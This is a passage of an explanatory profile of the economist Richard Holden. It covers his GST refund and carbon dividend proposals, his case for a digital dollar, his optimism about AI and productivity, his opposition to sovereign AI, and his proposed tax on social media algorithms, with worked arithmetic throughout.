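These effects are large enough to change who wins. The study doesn't establish whether the justices persuade one another, defer to expertise or trade votes, but a dislike of dissenting would not by itself explain changed outcomes. The study also includes forecasts for two recent appointments, based on data that end before either. If Amy Coney Barrett votes like Antonin Scalia, for whom she once worked, replacing Ruth Bader Ginsburg with her would make each of the other justices 4.7 percentage points more likely to vote conservative, adding 0.38 conservative votes per case on top of her own. Replacing Anthony Kennedy with Brett Kavanaugh would have almost no effect, because their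 views are similar.

### A broader GST with a refund

Holden's main policy proposals are joint work with Rosalind Dixon, a constitutional lawyer at UNSW. In their book *From Free to Fair Markets* (2022), they propose raising Australia's goods and services tax (GST) from 10% to 15% and applying it to everything. A refund of $1,800 a year would cover the tax on the first $12,000 of spending. By August 2025 Holden was proposing a refund of $3,300, which would cover the tax on the first $22,000, according to OpenVoiceNews Australia's *Economist Pushes 15% GST in Tax Overhaul* (2025).

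Clyne and Nolan (2025) point out in *Are GST Exemptions Fair?* that around half of Australian spending is free of GST, including spending on fresh fruit and vegetables and education fees. They wrote the paper for the e61 Institute, where Holden is a fellow. One problem with the exemptions is that households with the same ability to pay can face different tax bills just because they buy different things.

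The main objection is that taxing essentials would hurt struggling families. Holden's answer is the refund. A household that spends $22,000 before tax, half of it on items now exempt, pays $1,100 in GST. Under the 2025 version it would pay $3,300 and get all of it back. A household spending $33,000 would break even, and one spending $60,000 would pay $2,700 more than it does now. With the refund proposed in the book, the break-even point would be $18,000. The break-even point is also lower for families who spend a larger share of their money on exempt items. If that share is 70%, it is $27,500 under the 2025 version.

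Before refunds, the change would roughly triple GST revenue by raising the average rate on all spending from 5% to 15%. After refunds, if people's spending stays the same, the 2025 version would raise extra money only if spending averages more than $33,000 per refund. The effect on both households and the budget therefore depends heavily on whether refunds go to households or to individuals. A couple spending $60,000 would be $2,700 worse off with one refund but $600 better off with two.

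Grattan Institute's *GST Reform Package* (2015) took a different approach to compensation, combining higher welfare payments with cuts to the two lowest income tax rates. The think tank acknowledged a concern that governments might let the payments lose value over time, and suggested overcompensating the poorest at the start. Holden's refund would also lose value unless it rose with prices.

Holden and Dixon had already used the idea of a refund in their carbon dividend plan, published in 2018 and updated in 2019. They proposed taxing carbon emissions at $50 a tonne and returning the revenue to the public in equal payments of about $1,300 per adult. Higher energy prices take a larger share of a poor household's income, but they argued that most poor households would get back more than they paid because they use less energy in total than rich ones. The payment wouldn't depend on a person's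 own emissions, so people would still save money by cutting theirs. If businesses passed on the whole tax, an adult would break even at 26 tonnes a year. Someone on a low income who has to drive long distances could still pay more than they got back.

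## Newspaper columns and the turn to AI

Holden said in the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *Featured Fellow* that he had written a weekly newspaper column "for a decade". He was speaking after the Manos Institute opened, so the column dates from about 2015 or 2016. For years it ran as "Vital Signs" in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public. The investment newsletter Firstlinks carried one of the columns, on negative gearing, the rule that lets landlords deduct rental losses from their other taxable income. Holden wanted the government to clamp down on these deductions.

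He now writes for the Australian Financial Review, which published nearly fifty of his columns between mid-May 2025 and early April 2026. Eight were about the Reserve Bank of Australia and interest rates. Most of the others were about tax, productivity, energy or the performance of the treasurer, Jim Chalmers. Five dealt with AI and one with social media algorithms.

During the pandemic Holden called any talk of raising interest rates "a huge mistake". By August 2025 he was telling readers not to expect many more cuts, because he saw upward pressure on prices. His views on climate policy have been steadier. He has long wanted a carbon price and criticises governments for choosing costlier measures. In October 2025 he judged Chalmers's 1,250 days in office harshly. Five days later, *Richard Holden should back his own best idea, not bash Chalmers* (2025), in the Australian Financial Review,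 argued that he would do better to press the government to adopt his own reforms.

### The case for a digital dollar

Before Holden took up AI, much of his writing on technology was about money. In *Money in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), he urges the US government to issue a digital dollar, or "fedcoin". People would hold this central bank digital currency as a direct claim on the central bank, like a banknote, whereas an ordinary bank balance is a claim on a commercial bank. Holden drafted the book in 30 days, according to Capital Brief's *Economist Richard Holden on his AI optimism and the case for major tax reform*.

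Holden expects cash to disappear and smart contracts, the self-executing programs he had studied with Anup Malani, to make digital money more useful than traditional money. Whoever issues the digital currency that becomes the world's reserve currency would then have even more power than the United States has now. China or a company such as Amazon, Google or Apple might issue it first, so he concludes that the US should move before they do.

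The weakest step in the argument is from a useful currency to a dominant one. Foreigners hold dollars largely because they trust American courts and can easily buy and sell American government bonds. A digital yuan would offer neither advantage. In any case, President Trump signed an order in January 2025 forbidding federal agencies to issue a central bank digital currency. By May Holden was writing that the dollar might be about to lose its dominance, as the British pound had.

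### AI as a cure for slow productivity growth

The Capital Brief interview came out around the time of the book and has "AI optimism" in its headline, so Holden was publicly optimistic about AI by 2024. AI is not one of his research fields, and the topics on his UNSW BusinessThink profile, which range from political districting to blockchain, do not include it. The profile also links to an October 2024 article on AI and work. MIT's *How AI is changing work and boosting economic productivity* (2024) notes that the article featured a paper by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI could profitably take over by the average saving on each, and estimated a total productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years.

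Holden is much more hopeful about AI. In June 2025 he argued in the Financial Review that AI, robots and smarter technology could be an economic "lifeline", and that Australia should not follow Europe into regulation that kills innovation. He explained his reasons more fully in UNSW BusinessThink's *Danielle Wood on what Australia gets wrong about productivity*. Wood chairs the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body. Australia's output per hour of work had grown by only 0.4% a year over the previous decade, the slowest rate in 60 years. Holden put this down partly to taxes that discourage investment, inflexible labour markets and the shift towards services. He also pointed out that no technology had given productivity a big boost since the internet, or perhaps the personal computer. He called AI "our biggest opportunity" to raise productivity and warned against "knee-jerk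 regulation" before anyone knows "how far it can go".

The Productivity Commission's early estimate is that AI will add more than 4% to output per hour over ten years, worth about $4,300 a year to each Australian. Spread evenly, that is about 0.4 percentage points a year, which would double the recent growth rate. Growth would still be less than half the late-1990s rate of more than 2%.

Holden made much the same case in May 2026. Simson (2026), in *Navigating Economic Flux Right Now*, recounts a conversation in which Holden applied a Bob Dylan line to AI regulation: "Don't criticise what you can't understand." Her account compares AI to electricity, which brought a step change in productivity. But factory owners took decades to rearrange their buildings around electric motors, so the gains from AI may also come slowly. Electricity also spread alongside wiring codes and licensed electricians,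 which suggests that early safety rules need not stop a technology from spreading.

If nobody knows how far AI can go, its potential harm is also unknown. Whether a government should wait to regulate depends on which mistakes it can undo. The reasoning in Holden's July 2025 column on the value of keeping options open applies here. If the damage is repairable, a government that waits can still regulate later. Otherwise, an early rule might keep more options open than it closes. Wood is more specific than Holden, and wants governments to fill gaps in existing law and avoid broad rules written for AI alone.

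### Should Australia build its own AI?

Holden is keen for Australians to use AI but does not want their government to build it. His column of 7 September 2025, *The Australian Government Must Resist the Temptation to Build Sovereign Artificial Intelligence*, opens with a scene from *The Social Network*, the film about Facebook, in which the entrepreneur Sean Parker tells the founders not to spoil the site with advertising when they don't yet know how big it can get. The newspaper's summary of the column calls the idea of the Australian government competing with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the rest "flat-out delusional".

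Sovereign AI means AI models or computing capacity that a country builds or controls itself, and writers differ on which of these they want. The cost of competing with OpenAI is a strong objection to a government-built frontier model, one that matches the best in the world, but a weaker objection to more modest plans. InnovationAus' *Scott Farquhar is wrong*, for example, argues for home-grown AI on grounds of control. It calls for defence and intelligence agencies to have a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and for Australians' data to stay in the country.

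Holden supports paying for resilience in some cases. During the pandemic he argued that it made sense to manufacture certain equipment in Australia even if imports were cheaper, and in 2025 he called for more investment in "sovereign" research. But in a column three weeks after the one on AI, he complained that people talk about "sovereign capability" without making clear what they mean. In October he asked for a coherent way to decide which industries are strategic enough for public money.

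Australians had a practical reason to think about this the following year. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's latest frontier models, Mythos and Fable, because of concerns about their safety guardrails, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was at first open only to organisations vetted by the US government, according to the Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests*. QUT's *The US government can shut off access to AI at will* warns that the same export law covers any frontier model that runs in the United States, whichever company owns it.

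*Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, in the defence and security publication The Strategist, draws the opposite conclusion to Holden's. Its author points out that Anthropic suspended foreign access on the evening of the order, and says a foreign "off-switch" is a vulnerability once AI runs government services. The author proposes treating computing power as critical infrastructure, making foreign companies reserve part of their Australian data centres for local use, and building a model that Australia owns. The example is Mistral, founded in France in 2023 by three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, which became Europe's most valuable AI company within two years. But Mistral is a private company, so it is poor evidence that a government could do the same.

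People writing after the cut-off also support the cost argument. The United States Studies Centre calls the costs "prohibitive" and says Australia has few natural advantages. It recommends trying to influence how the US shares models with its allies, which would be much cheaper but would leave the decision to the US government.

In Simson's account, Holden said the hold-up problem, a subject of his own research, had "gone global", with Germany having relied on Russia for 55% of its gas and the US on Taiwan for 95% of its advanced computer chips. An Australian hospital that reorganises its work around an American model is similarly exposed, because it cannot easily recover the money it has spent if the terms change. If the model saves the hospital $10 million a year, and a weaker one that it can run on its own computers would save $6 million, then losing access costs $4 million a year with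 the weaker model ready as a fallback, instead of $10 million. Australia does not have to build the fallback, since Mistral and others publish models that anyone can download. The June restriction therefore strengthens the case for local computing capacity and a spare model, but does little to support the plan that Holden called delusional.

Another argument for making more AI in Australia is economic and does not depend on any cut-off. The federal minister Andrew Charlton says that Australians adopted the last wave of technology very quickly and "got cleaned out". About 71 cents of every dollar spent on digital advertising in Australia goes to Google or Meta, and Uber has roughly 80% of the ride-share market. But money leaving the country is not by itself a loss, because Australians got services they wanted in return. To answer Holden, Charlton would need to show that a local product could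 have earned more than it cost to build.

### Creative destruction and the AI giants

In October 2025 Holden devoted a column to the Nobel press conference of Philippe Aghion, his former doctoral adviser. Joel Mokyr received half of that year's economics prize, and Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for their theory of growth through "creative destruction", according to Academia Europaea's *Philippe Aghion awarded The Sveriges Riksbank Prize* (2025). In their model, a company invests in research because a better product will earn it a temporary monopoly. The same product wipes out the profits of the previous leader, and sooner or later someone does this to the new leader too. Average growth is roughly

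growth = innovations per year × ln(factor by which each one raises productivity)

If each innovation raises productivity by 10% and one arrives every five years, growth is about 1.9% a year. AI might therefore raise growth either by being a large innovation itself or by making other innovations more frequent. Wood finds the second possibility more exciting.

On AI, Aghion talked about past predictions of mass job destruction. In *Market for doom*, Partridge (2026) gives the example of Jeremy Rifkin, who forecast in 1995 that automation would leave most of the world's workforce without work within a generation. Global unemployment is now about 5%. Failures like this are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but they are weaker evidence about AI if it can also do the new jobs that people would otherwise move into, which earlier machines mostly could not.

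According to RTÉ, Aghion also told reporters that Europe must not let the US and China become the technological leaders. This aim is more ambitious than Holden's for Australia, but Europe's economy is many times larger.

In November Holden argued that one of the competing AI giants will lose heavily, but that investors who have not bet on a single company or a single debt offering can "relax and enjoy the ride". An investor who puts equal amounts into five companies is still 20% ahead if four gain 50% and the fifth goes bankrupt. The advice is sound as long as the winners' gains outweigh the loser's losses. But if all five have spent too much on data centres and their shares fall together, holding all five will not help her.

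### A tax on social media algorithms

In February 2026 Holden proposed a "sin tax" on social media, like those on cigarettes or carbon. The newspaper's summary refers to mathematics showing that algorithms can be addictive. *Bad Networks*, his paper with Robert Akerlof and the economist DJ Thornton in the *Journal of Public Economics*, provides a case for such a tax that does not depend on addiction. In its model, people may join a harmful network because being left out would be even worse (Donaldson 2026, *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*).

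In a simplified version, 35 of 100 students enjoy the status they get from a platform and join at once. The authors call these students "instigators" and the other 65 "resistors". Each resistor loses 3 by using the platform, but a student who stays off loses 10 multiplied by the share of students who have joined. Once the instigators are on, that loss is 3.5, which is more than 3, so the resistors join too. A resistor who then left alone would lose 10 instead of 3, so nobody leaves. This is a Nash equilibrium, in which no one can do better by changing only their own decision. Yet all the resistors would be better off if the platform had never existed.

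The usual economic remedy is a tax equal to the harm each user does to others. It would fail in this example because users harm only the people who stay out, so the tax would be zero once everyone had joined. To get resistors to leave, it would have to exceed 7. Akerlof, Holden and Thornton reach a similar conclusion in their own model, where a tax may need to be high enough to eliminate the bad equilibrium, and a ban may be necessary. The alternative is to stop the network from forming. In the example, no resistor would join if there were fewer than 30 instigators. Akerlof, Holden and Thornton cite Australia's ban on social media for under-16s as a policy of this kind, although Holden says its effectiveness "remains to be seen".

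The best evidence for the trap comes from a survey of university students that the authors cite. On average, students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks, but would have paid $28 to have it switched off for everyone, themselves included. Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues ran the survey, and have since discussed possible government responses in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). In *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report experimental evidence that addiction also drives about one-third of social media use. A trap and an addiction can both keep the same person online, but they call for different remedies. A tool that limits her own use may help with the addiction, but to escape the trap she needs her friends to leave with her.

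Holden suggests taxing either usage or the harmful algorithms. The second option is aimed at the platforms, which can attract more users by intensifying the competition for likes and followers, even when this makes those users worse off. Between 2019 and 2021 Instagram experimented with hiding the number of likes. Other research found that this reduced loneliness and negative feelings, but Instagram made it optional. A tax could give a platform a reason to make such a change the default. However, a tax office can count tonnes of carbon but would struggle to verify how much harm an algorithm does, and a platform would have every reason to dispute the figure. Firms leave quality out of their contracts because it is similarly hard to prove.

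### "Doomers" and finite resources

Holden's column of 24 March 2026 linked the AI boom to *The Population Bomb*, the 1968 book by the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had died that month. Holden argued that "doomers" are repeatedly wrong because finite resources do not limit growth if efficiency improves faster than we grow.

The arithmetic is correct. If output grows by 2% a year while the resources needed for each unit of output fall by 3%, total resource use shrinks by about 1.1% a year. All future use then adds up to about 94 times this year's, so a stock equal to 100 years of current use would never run out. If resources per unit fall by only 1% a year, total use grows and the same stock runs out in about 70 years.

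The argument therefore depends on whether efficiency improves faster than output. Ehrlich's mistakes are a reason to take that possibility seriously, but they do not guarantee it for every resource. AI could help by finding ways to use less energy and material, though it also needs a great deal of electricity. The argument is about scarcity and has no bearing on whether people could lose control of AI systems.
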